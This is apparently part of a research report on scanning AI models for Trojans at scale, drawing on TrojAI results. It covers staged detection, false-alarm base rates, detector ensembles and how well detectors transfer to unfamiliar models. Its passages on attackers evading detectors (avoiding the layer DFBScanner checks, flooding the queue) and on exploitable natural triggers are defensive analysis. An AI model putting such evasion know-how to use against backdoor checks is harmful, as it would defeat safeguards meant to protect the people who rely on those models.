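Reese and colleagues suggest this in two places, but only as an idea for later work. In their chapter on weight analysis, they propose reading the weights first and then searching the suspicious models for a trigger. Most models would take little time, and each alarm would come with a trigger the agency could test. In their chapter on removing Trojans, they recommend pairing less accurate defences that need little computation with accurate ones that need more. Their example is a filter that sets aside suspicious inputs to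 a model, which is a different task from inspecting the model itself. Neither passage gives times or error rates, so the error rates in the examples below are assumptions.

### How much time staging saves

The average scan takes

average time per model = *t₁* + *q* × *t₂*

where *t₁* is the time for the quick test, *t₂* is the time for the full scan, and *q* is the share of models that the quick test flags. If the quick test takes 5 seconds and the full scan takes 600, one GPU can handle 1,000 models a day as long as *q* is no more than (86.4 − 5) ÷ 600, or 13.6%.

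These times are realistic for some kinds of model. For question-answering models, the International Computer Science Institute's weight detector took about 12 seconds in round 15, and DBS, which searches for trigger words, took 532 seconds in round 8. With these two detectors, *q* could be as high as 13.9%.

Suppose 1,000 models arrive and 20 have Trojans, the 2% rate that the U.S. Army Research Office planned for some later tests. The quick test catches 90% of the Trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones, so it sends 18 Trojaned models and 98 clean ones to the full scan. The average time per model is 5 + 0.116 × 600, or about 75 seconds, and the whole batch takes just under 21 hours. If the full scan catches 95% of the Trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, the operator ends up with about 17 true alarms and 5 false ones.

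| Design | Trojans found, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | GPUs for 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test only | 18 | 98 | 16% | 1 |
| Full scan of every model | 19 | 49 | 28% | 7 |
| Quick test, then full scan | 17 | 5 | 78% | 1 |

The staged design finds two fewer Trojans than fully scanning every model, but it needs a seventh as many GPUs and produces a tenth as many false alarms.

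The schedule is tight. One GPU can run 135 full scans a day, and the average day requires 116. The number of flagged models varies by chance, and on about one day in 50 it would exceed 135 even if nothing else changed. An attacker could also fill the queue by submitting clean models that the quick test would flag.

Staging saves much less time when Trojans are common. If half of the 1,000 models had Trojans, as in a typical TrojAI round, the quick test would send 500 of them on to the next stage, and the average time per model would be 305 seconds. The teams in TrojAI's rounds therefore had little reason to build a staged detector.

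Scanning in stages doesn't suit every kind of model. For the object detectors of round 13, the weight detector was slower than ODSCAN's search for triggers, so it would have made a poor quick test. In the image round of September 2022, the linear weight classifier ranked models better than the entries that searched for triggers. If the classifier had been the quick test and a trigger search the full scan, the full scan might have cleared Trojaned models that the quick test had correctly flagged.

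### Why most alarms can be false

The quick test in the example is right about 90% of the time, but only 16% of the models it flags have Trojans. Clean models outnumber Trojaned ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on clean models can produce more false alarms than true ones.

The base rate, meaning the share of all scanned models that have a Trojan, enters the calculation through the odds:

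odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of Trojaned models flagged ÷ share of clean models flagged)

The ratio in brackets is 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9, for the quick test and 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, for the full scan. If a model fails both, the odds that it has a Trojan rise by a factor of 9 × 19, or 171. At a base rate of 2%, the odds start at 20 to 980, or 0.0204, and rise to 3.49, which is a probability of 78%.

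| Base rate | True alarms, quick test only | True alarms, both stages | False alarms per Trojan found, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 2% | 16% | 78% | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 15% | 6 |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 1.7% | 58 |

Nobody knows what share of the models an agency might acquire have Trojans. People who have tried TrojAI's methods on public models have found no coordinated attack, so the share could be far below 2%. If one model in 10,000 had a Trojan, an operator scanning 1,000 a day would investigate about five false alarms every day and find a real Trojan about every 12 days. At least half the alarms would then be real only if the two stages together wrongly flagged no more than about one clean model in 11,700. None of TrojAI's test sets had enough clean models to measure a false-alarm rate that low.

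The same formula corrects the probabilities from a detector tuned on a set in which half the models had Trojans. There, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a model has a Trojan. At a base rate of 2%, multiplying those odds by 0.0204 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of 16%. An operator who skips this step will think most alarms are nearly certain when most are false.

### When two detectors make the same mistakes

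These calculations assume that the two stages make their errors independently, but a natural weakness in a clean model could cause both to flag it. In the example, the full scan would wrongly flag 49 of the 980 clean models if it scanned them all. With independent errors, about 5 of those 49 are among the 98 clean models that the quick test sends to the full scan. In the worst case, all 49 are among the 98, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 78% to 26%.

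If the two stages miss the same Trojans, together they catch slightly more than if they miss different ones. The quick test misses two of the 20 Trojans, and the full scan would miss one of the 20. If the full scan's miss is one of those two, it catches all 18 Trojans it receives, and the total is 18 instead of 17. However, the operator then can't use the full scan to find out what the quick test is missing.

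Some evidence suggests that different detectors wrongly flag the same clean models. Analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector in rounds 1 to 12 and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. Their counts add up to 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%, and the share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds. If five teams each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models at random, at least three would flag the same model only 0.9% of the time. With two teams, however, a single team counts as half, so chance alone would give 19%. Rounds with few good entries may therefore exaggerate the overlap.

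The misjudged models also shared some traits. In the sentiment round of March 2021, half of them came from one dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, although the evaluators had used 11 datasets. In several rounds, the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models, even though the planners had hoped that such training would reduce false alarms. The analysts did not establish a cause, and many models with the same settings were judged correctly.

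Reese and colleagues also report that in rounds 1 to 9, the average correlation between the scores of two good submissions was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Some agreement is inevitable, because good detectors all tend to give Trojaned models high scores. If half the models had Trojans and the detectors answered only yes or no, two detectors that were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have a correlation of 0.64. The measured figures are higher, which suggests that the detectors shared errors, but many of the submissions were successive versions of one team's detector. A weight detector and a trigger search might well share fewer errors.

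### What the quick test misses

If the quick test clears a Trojaned model, that model never gets the full scan. So if the quick test catches 90% of Trojans, the staged design can't catch more than 90%, however good the full scan is.

An operator can catch more Trojaned models by lowering the quick test's threshold, but this also sends more clean models to the next stage. The table shows this trade-off for the same 1,000 models. It assumes that the quick test's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for clean models and one for Trojaned ones, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.965.

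| Trojans the quick test catches | Clean models it flags | Average seconds per model | GPUs for 1,000 a day | Trojans found after both stages | False alarms after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 40 | 1 | 15.2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 75 | 1 | 17.1 | 5 |
| 95% | 18% | 122 | 2 | 18.1 | 9 |
| 99% | 41% | 256 | 3 | 18.8 | 20 |

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. At the end of the process, the operator should reject a model if its probability *p* of having a Trojan satisfies

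*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a missed Trojan. Suppose a false alarm costs $20,000 in delay and analysts' time, and a missed Trojan costs $1 million. The operator should then reject any model with a probability above about 2%.

The quick test needs a much lower threshold. When it wrongly flags a clean model, the usual cost is only ten minutes on a GPU, because the full scan will clear the model 95% of the time. With the same costs, a full scan is worthwhile for any model with a probability above about 0.1%. (The benefit is 0.95 × $1 million × *p*, and the expected cost is about 0.05 × $20,000.)

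The number of GPUs may limit the operator before the costs do. Going from the 90% row to the 99% row takes two more GPUs. On average, this finds 1.7 more Trojans per 1,000 models, which is worth $1.7 million at the assumed costs. It also adds about 15 false alarms, which cost $300,000. The operator therefore has a good reason not to treat the one-GPU limit as fixed. If Trojans were 200 times rarer, though, the extra false alarms would cost more than finding the extra Trojans was worth.

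An attacker who knows how the quick test works can cause many more missed Trojans than a badly chosen threshold can. DFBScanner caught only 12% of the Trojaned models on one dataset when the attack avoided the layer that DFBScanner checks. At that rate, only two or three of the 20 Trojans in the example would reach the full scan.

One remedy is to send a random sample of the cleared models to the full scan. Suppose an attack makes the quick test miss all 20 Trojans. The quick test still flags 98 clean models, which leaves time for 37 more full scans a day. A random 37 of the 902 cleared models would include about 0.8 Trojaned models a day on average. The operator would probably notice within a few days that the quick test was failing, though the random checks would also produce about two false alarms a day. This works only if the full scan can find Trojans that the quick test misses.

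The operator also has to decide what to do with models that fail the quick test but pass the full scan. In the original example there are 94 of these, and about one has a Trojan, compared with 2 of the 884 that the quick test cleared. A model in the group of 94 is thus about four times as likely to have a Trojan, perhaps of a kind the full scan doesn't search for. For an important system, a third method may be worth trying.

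### Combining the scores of several detectors

An operator can also run several detectors on the same model and combine their scores, rather than running them one after another. The mathematical case for this dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and they judge independently. If five detectors are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

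The TrojAI evaluators tested this on rounds 1 to 9. They took every submission with a cross-entropy below 0.44 on the test models and tried two programs for combining those submissions' probabilities into one. LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty that drops the less useful detectors. The other program, based on a support vector machine, keeps all the detectors and can fit more complicated patterns. The evaluators trained both on the test set. The table gives the cross-entropy on the holdout set, where lower is better.

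| Round | Task | Detectors available | Best single detector | LASSO | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 5 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Images | 12 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Images | 17 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 10 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment | 20 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Sentiment | 7 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Names | 14 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
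| 8 | Question answering | 7 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | All three text tasks | 13 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

A combination beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds, by between 2 and 42%. This comparison slightly favours the single detectors, because the best one was chosen after the holdout results were known. The combinations would still win five rounds if the single detector were chosen by its test set results instead. They lost the other four rounds, and two combinations did worse than guessing.

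The main problem was probably overfitting. On the test models, which the evaluators had used for training, at least one combination beat every individual detector in all nine rounds. Between the test and holdout sets, the cross-entropy of the best individual detectors changed by an average of 14%, compared with 51% for LASSO and 60% for the support vector machine. The evaluators concluded that a good individual detector was more reliable.

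A further study of rounds 3 and 6 got better results with fewer detectors. It used random forests and looked for the smallest group of detectors that worked about as well as the full set. The evaluators measured how differently each pair of detectors ranked the models. They grouped detectors with similar rankings, took the best one from each group, and removed any whose scores they could shuffle without making the forest less accurate. In round 3 they also put one detector back, because the grouping had left out too many from a team whose detectors gave only two or three different scores.

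In round 3, this reduced 17 detectors to five. Together, the five had a cross-entropy of 0.149 on the holdout models, almost the same as the 0.148 for all 17 and about half that of the best single detector. In round 6, four of the seven detectors together scored 0.218, against 0.296 for the best single detector, although LASSO and the support vector machine had both failed in that round.

Part of the gain may come from adjusting the probabilities rather than from better separating Trojaned models from clean ones. But the evaluators also built a forest from each team's detectors alone, which allows the same adjustment. The best of these scored 0.233 in round 3 and 0.280 in round 6, so mixing teams clearly helped. The study doesn't give the forests' false positive rates, which an operator would need to predict the number of false alarms.

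Neither study gives running times, because the evaluators worked from stored scores instead of running the combined detectors. The leading detector in round 3 took 232 seconds per model. If the others took about as long, running five would take 1,160 seconds per model, and scanning 1,000 models a day would require 14 GPUs. Running all 17 would require 46 GPUs. If a quick test sent only 11.6% of the models on to the five detectors, the average would fall to 140 seconds per model and two GPUs would be enough.

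The evaluators also drew up a decision tree for round 3 that resembles a staged scan, with the drawback that every model needs two scans. The first detector outputs only 0.1 or 0.9, and that score determines which of two other detectors runs next. A high score from the second detector can override a low score from the first, so a Trojan that the first detector misses can still be caught. Single trees, particularly deep ones, could do much worse on new models, so the evaluators switched to forests.

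### How many models there are to scan

Public repositories now receive well over 1,000 new models a day. The *Models* page of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for anyone to download, listed 3,192,960 public models in autumn 2026. One scanner checking 1,000 a day would take almost nine years to get through them, and it would fall further behind every day. According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026), the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, a net increase of roughly 2,300 to 2,500 a day. AI World reports that Hugging Face added its second million models in 335 days, or about 3,000 a day.

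False alarms are a bigger obstacle to scanning new models than computing power. At 75 seconds per model, three GPUs could scan 2,500 a day. But the two stages in the example wrongly flag 0.5% of clean models, or about 12 a day among new models and 16,000 in a single scan of the whole catalogue. The calculation also assumes that suitable detectors exist for every kind of model in the catalogue, but some kinds have none.

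An operator could cover most downloads with far fewer scans by choosing the most popular models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. One scanner could check 200 models in under five hours, with about one false alarm expected. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's later figures, states that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Scanning those repositories, about 44,000 in all, would take 44 days. However, popularity is an imperfect guide to risk, because an attacker targeting one victim may only need that victim to download an obscure model.

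Loading time also depends on model size. According to Hugging Face, the median open model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, while the mean was 20.8 billion. With the same drive as in the earlier estimates, the median model loads in under two seconds, but one of mean size takes 83 seconds, nearly the whole time budget.

Many of the new models are modified versions of existing ones. According to Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research, versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, alone add 180 to 210 repositories a day. This could help a scanner because it can compare each version with the public original. But many versions are compressed copies that store each weight with fewer bits, and Reese and colleagues warn that compression can hide the traces of a Trojan or create similar traces in a clean model. The copies also often come from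 third parties. According to The AI Wire, Qwen itself published only 54 of the 28,531 Qwen conversions to one popular format for compressed models.

Scanning a model file for malicious code is a separate and much easier task. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions. Security software can list these and look for dangerous ones, such as a command to download a program, without running the model or understanding what it does. A Trojan in the weights adds no instructions. The stop-sign classifier with the sticky-note Trojan can have the same code and number of weights as a clean one and differ only in the values of the weights, so a malicious-code scan would pass both. Storing the model in a format that holds only numbers removes the danger from hidden code, but the Trojan still works.

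## How far measured accuracy carries over to unfamiliar models

A detector's TrojAI score measures how accurately it classified one type of model after its developers had studied labelled examples of that type. An agency would have to scan many types, including some that suppliers had trained in ways no reference model covers. If a detector is less accurate on these unfamiliar models, it will miss more Trojans and raise more false alarms than its test results suggest.

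### Moving a detector to another round

The TrojAI evaluators tested whether detectors for image classifiers stay accurate on unfamiliar models. They ran each detector submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4 (August 2020 to February 2021) on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used synthetic traffic signs, so the change was fairly small, but most detectors still did poorly outside their own round. The table gives the results that Reese and colleagues describe for the better teams.

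| Detectors from | Team | In their own round | In the other two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Purdue | Good | Slightly useful in round 3, poor in round 4 |
| Round 2 | SRI | Good | Slightly useful in both |
| Round 3 | UC San Diego and Arm | Good | Poor in both |
| Round 3 | SRI | A little worse than San Diego | A little better than San Diego |
| Round 3 | Purdue | Good | Several good in round 2, none good in round 4 |
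| Round 4 | SRI | Good | Poor in both |
| Round 4 | Purdue | Good | Some good in round 2 and fair in round 3 |

Purdue's later detectors transferred best, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But by round 4, Purdue's developers had already worked with models from rounds 2 and 3. An agency needs a detector to work on models that appear after it is finished, and none of Purdue's detectors from rounds 2 and 3 did well in round 4.

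Part of the loss in accuracy may be repairable. The evaluators compared the detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes probabilities that are all too high or too low even when the ranking is good. Some detectors may therefore still have ranked the new models well, and an operator could correct their probabilities with some labelled examples. If a detector no longer ranked the models well, the operator would need a new one.

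Accuracy dropped much more sharply in the language-model rounds, from four perfect ROC-AUCs in April 2024 to none above 0.6 in October, when the Trojans no longer produced fixed text. The October cross-entropies were above 1.0, which is worse than guessing. The teams submitted these detectors to the October round itself, so they were free to adapt their methods to it.

### Overfitting to the reference models

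A detector overfits if it learns quirks of its training examples instead of general signs of a Trojan. In TrojAI, teams could overfit to the labelled reference models or, through repeated submissions, to the withheld test models. The evaluators checked for both in round 4 by comparing each submission's results on the reference, test and holdout models.

Some submissions overfitted to the reference models. Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on those models but poorly on both withheld sets, test and holdout. Its fifth did worse on the reference models but better on the withheld sets, and was the first to reach the round's target. SRI's last submission showed the same trade-off. None of the teams examined did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that they had extracted information from the leaderboard.

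A leaderboard score from that round is therefore a fair guide to how a detector would do on more models of the same kind. But an operator who retunes a detector should distrust its score on the models used for tuning, and set aside some labelled models to test the detector on.

### Which properties of a model affect detection

The evaluators hoped to map a "zone of correct operation", the kinds of model on which a detector can be trusted. For each good detector, they trained a decision tree to predict from a model's recorded settings whether the detector would classify it correctly. They then calculated how much each setting contributed to the predictions. The Johns Hopkins analysts applied their causal-link program to some of the same rounds.

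| Property | Main result | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Little effect in most rounds. An exception was question answering in August 2023, with 94% accuracy on MobileBERT and 74% on Tiny RoBERTa. | Fairly firm, for architectures the teams knew |
| Number of classes | Models with few classes were harder. In September 2022, accuracy was 76% below 15 classes and 87% above. | Moderate: February 2023 agrees, but two teams showed opposite patterns in round 4 |
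| Number of triggers | In round 4, models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one. | Both methods support this for round 4, but the trees found no effect in September 2022 |
| Type of trigger | In September 2022, accuracy on Trojaned models was more than 20% lower if they had no Instagram-style filter. | Moderate: the type of trigger also mattered in several text rounds |
| The model's own accuracy | Less accurate models were harder in round 4, and more accurate ones in September 2022. | Contradictory |
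| Adversarial training | The causal program linked it to detector scores in rounds 4 and 6. | Weak: the trees found almost no effect in round 6, and the causal analysis of round 10 was inconclusive |

Two malware rounds also gave opposite results for deeper networks. In round 12, the detectors were right about 83% of networks with seven or more layers and 90% of those with fewer. In round 17, they were right about 95% of networks with five or more layers and 87% of those with fewer. Networks that used tanh, a common function for a neuron's output, were easier to judge in round 12 and harder in round 17. The attacks and detectors changed between the rounds, so depth and tanh may not have caused these reversals.

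The margins of error in the final report make many of these results look more certain than they are. For the object detectors of August 2022, the analysis counts 10,077 cases, but these come from 70 Trojan detectors classifying the same 144 models, and many of the 70 are versions of one another. In a reinforcement learning round, accuracy fell to 29% for one trigger pattern, but the counts imply that only one agent had this pattern and that 17 detectors classified it. The evaluators also scored the decision trees on data that included the trees' training examples, so a tree could get a high score partly by memorising them.

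An operator therefore can't yet use a model's specifications to reliably predict how often a given detector will be wrong about it.

### Unseen architectures and attacks

A model's architecture affects accuracy much more when the detector was not trained on it. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested MNTD and ULP, which classify a model by its outputs on a few trained inputs. On traffic-sign classifiers with a simple architecture used in the detectors' training, the two methods had ROC-AUCs between 0.92 and 0.98. On MobileNetV2, which was absent from training, they scored between 0.47 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

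Two clean models with different architectures can respond quite differently to the same input. The classifier that judges a model from its outputs has learned what clean and Trojaned outputs look like for the architecture it was trained on, and a new architecture's outputs fall outside both groups.

ArcGen is designed to remove differences due to architecture from a model's outputs before judging whether the model is Trojaned. It passes the outputs through two extra layers, which it trains against a second network that predicts the architecture, until that network can no longer do so. ArcGen also trains on sets of Trojaned models that have the same trigger and target but different architectures, to make their processed outputs similar. On unseen architectures, ArcGen raised the ROC-AUC by up to 42.5%.

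In preparation, Yang and colleagues trained 256 clean and 256 Trojaned models for each of three architectures, or 1,536 models for each of three image tasks. For larger photographs, they cut this to 64 of each because training took too long. The test was easier than scanning a real queue in one respect, because the defender knew what task each model performed and had training data from the same source. A defender might not have this information or data for a poorly documented model.

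Detectors can fail just as badly on a new kind of attack, as ODSCAN did on Trojans that affect a whole scene. Its accuracy in that test was a constant 50%, which may mean that it gave every model the same verdict, if half of the models were clean. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports that its own detector averaged 96% on these Trojans in two combinations of dataset and architecture, so they leave a trace, but not the one ODSCAN tests for. Attackers can also adapt to a detector they know about, so its accuracy may fall over time even on familiar kinds of model.

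### Natural Trojans

An unfamiliar model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted. The Johns Hopkins analysts give the example of a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the network may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An adversary could then disguise a base by building a soccer field there. The analysts call this a "natural vulnerability" rather than a Trojan, because "Trojan" implies intent.

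The researchers looked for such weaknesses in three ways. They started with the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged, but did not show that anything was wrong with these models.

In the September 2022 image round, the scanning software searched directly for patches that would make a model misclassify signs in a consistent way. It added each patch to the picture before applying the usual fog and rain effects, as the evaluators had done with the planted triggers. It tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, with five random starts for each.

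Large patches worked on most pictures, in both clean and Trojaned models. A 16-pixel patch in the corner of a 256-pixel picture typically worked less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign most closely resembled TrojAI's triggers. Apart from those that reproduced a planted trigger, none worked on more than 80% of pictures, while planted triggers worked nearly every time. Random noise and plain black patches did much worse, so the weakness depended on a particular pattern.

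The search found planted triggers surprisingly often. The analysts examined the small patches that worked on more than 80% of pictures in Trojaned models. When the search started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches sent the pictures to that trigger's target.

The analysts concluded that natural weaknesses didn't appear to have distorted the programme's scores, but the evidence for this is thin. In the round they examined, only one of the 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half of the teams, so they could hardly test whether natural weaknesses cause shared false alarms. The August 2022 object-detection round, where 8 of 72 clean models were misjudged that widely, might have been more informative.

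The third search used a network that classifies satellite images and is right 67% of the time. The analysts checked whether its errors depended on things that shouldn't matter, such as cloud cover or the time of day. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed greatly from the rate at other times. But they had tried many time windows and kept the largest difference, which makes it look more significant than it is. They left the comparison with detectors' false alarms to later work.

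The programme has no count of natural Trojans in language models. The final report has a chapter on them, but its experiments use only planted Trojans. They show that a Trojaned model's attention to its trigger word is unusual, and the chapter suggests a similar study of natural Trojans as a next step.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found at least one natural Trojan in each of the 56 normally trained models they studied, most of them public image and text models. Using 20 known attacks to guide their search, they found 315 in total, while existing scanners found at most 65. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made one ImageNet classifier misclassify 94% of 50,000 pictures as the same class. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a text model classify 90% of positive film reviews as negative.

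The two groups' results may differ because they allowed different changes to the input and studied different models. The Johns Hopkins analysts allowed only patches that could pass for TrojAI's triggers, and many of their models had been through adversarial training. Tao and colleagues allowed many more kinds of change and reported the weaknesses they found in ordinary public models. An attacker who can alter a digital picture directly has the freedom that Tao and colleagues assumed, while one who has to put a sticker on a road sign has much less.

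### False alarm or useful warning

If a scanner flags a model because of a natural Trojan, the alarm is false under TrojAI's rules, since nobody inserted a Trojan. This rule makes practical sense because the agency may reject a flagged model or accuse its supplier of sabotage, which would be unfair to a supplier who trained on honest data.

Tao and colleagues argue that natural Trojans are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both in the same way. The attacker needs a copy of the model and a few example inputs, but no access to the training, so almost anyone can meet these requirements if the model is public. Reese and colleagues partly agree, and write that some of TrojAI's methods can help find and fix safety flaws.

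If every normally trained model has a natural Trojan, though, detecting one does little to show which models to trust. A scanner that caught them all would flag all 1,000 models every day. A scan is more useful if it measures how small the patch is, how often it works and whether an attacker could use it outside a laboratory. The agency could also try to repair the weaknesses it finds. Tao and colleagues removed the ones they studied by retraining, which lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

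A scanner could therefore use a filter such as Ex-Ray to report natural Trojans separately from suspected sabotage, instead of discarding some of the alarms. The filter would sometimes be wrong, so a model for a critical system should be repaired either way.

### Trojans that work only part of the time

TrojAI's official test models had reliable triggers, but an attacker may not need a reliable one. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

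The evaluators also tested detectors on models they had rejected because the Trojan was too weak. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a Trojaned model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 on triggered inputs to be accepted, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Most detectors still did nearly as well on these as on the official test models, so they evidently didn't depend on the Trojan being reliable. Performance didn't drop noticeably more for the best detectors than for the others.

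The language-model detectors lost accuracy in the rerun of the four perfect entries from April 2024, which tested them on "weak" triggers. Some of those triggers may have worked nine times in ten. If so, a small loss of trigger reliability was enough to make a detector miss Trojans when it had previously made no ranking errors.

### Preparation as the limit on throughput

Each new kind of model may need new reference models, new thresholds and sometimes new software. If one new kind of image classifier arrives each week and the detector needs 50 reference models for it, training them at 5 to 10 GPU hours each would occupy two or three GPUs all week. Scanning the week's 7,000 models at 5 seconds each would take one GPU less than ten hours. With 512 reference models, the number Yang and colleagues used for each architecture, the training would occupy 16 to 31 GPUs.

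Training the 50 reference models would also take ten GPUs 25 to 50 hours, during which the new models would have to wait or go through unscanned. Less preparation is needed if most of the queue consists of variants of a few public models, and more if the detector has separate settings for each combination of architecture and dataset. Yu and colleagues covered 12 architectures and four datasets, which allows up to 48 combinations.

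Detectors take human effort as well as computing time. Reese and colleagues write that teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round, and list detectors that need less retuning among the goals for future research. The evaluators also couldn't run earlier detectors on the September 2022 image models. The detectors couldn't load them because PyTorch, the software library for building and running the networks, had changed.

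One alternative is to make the comparison models from the suspect itself. Reese and colleagues describe a method that trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect, then tests for statistical differences between the students and the suspect. A Trojaned suspect differs from its students in ways that a clean one doesn't. The researchers call this one of the most successful methods when reference models are scarce, but it requires training new models for every scan. If each scan used ten students and each student took five minutes to train on one GPU, scanning 1,000 models a day would require 35 GPUs.

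Before relying on a detector for a new kind of model, an operator should at least run it on some models known to be clean. This is only a rough check, because a detector that flags none of 30 clean models could still have a false positive rate of about 10%. Some kinds of model have no TrojAI results to start from. Reese and colleagues list audio and speech models, larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the programme did not cover.
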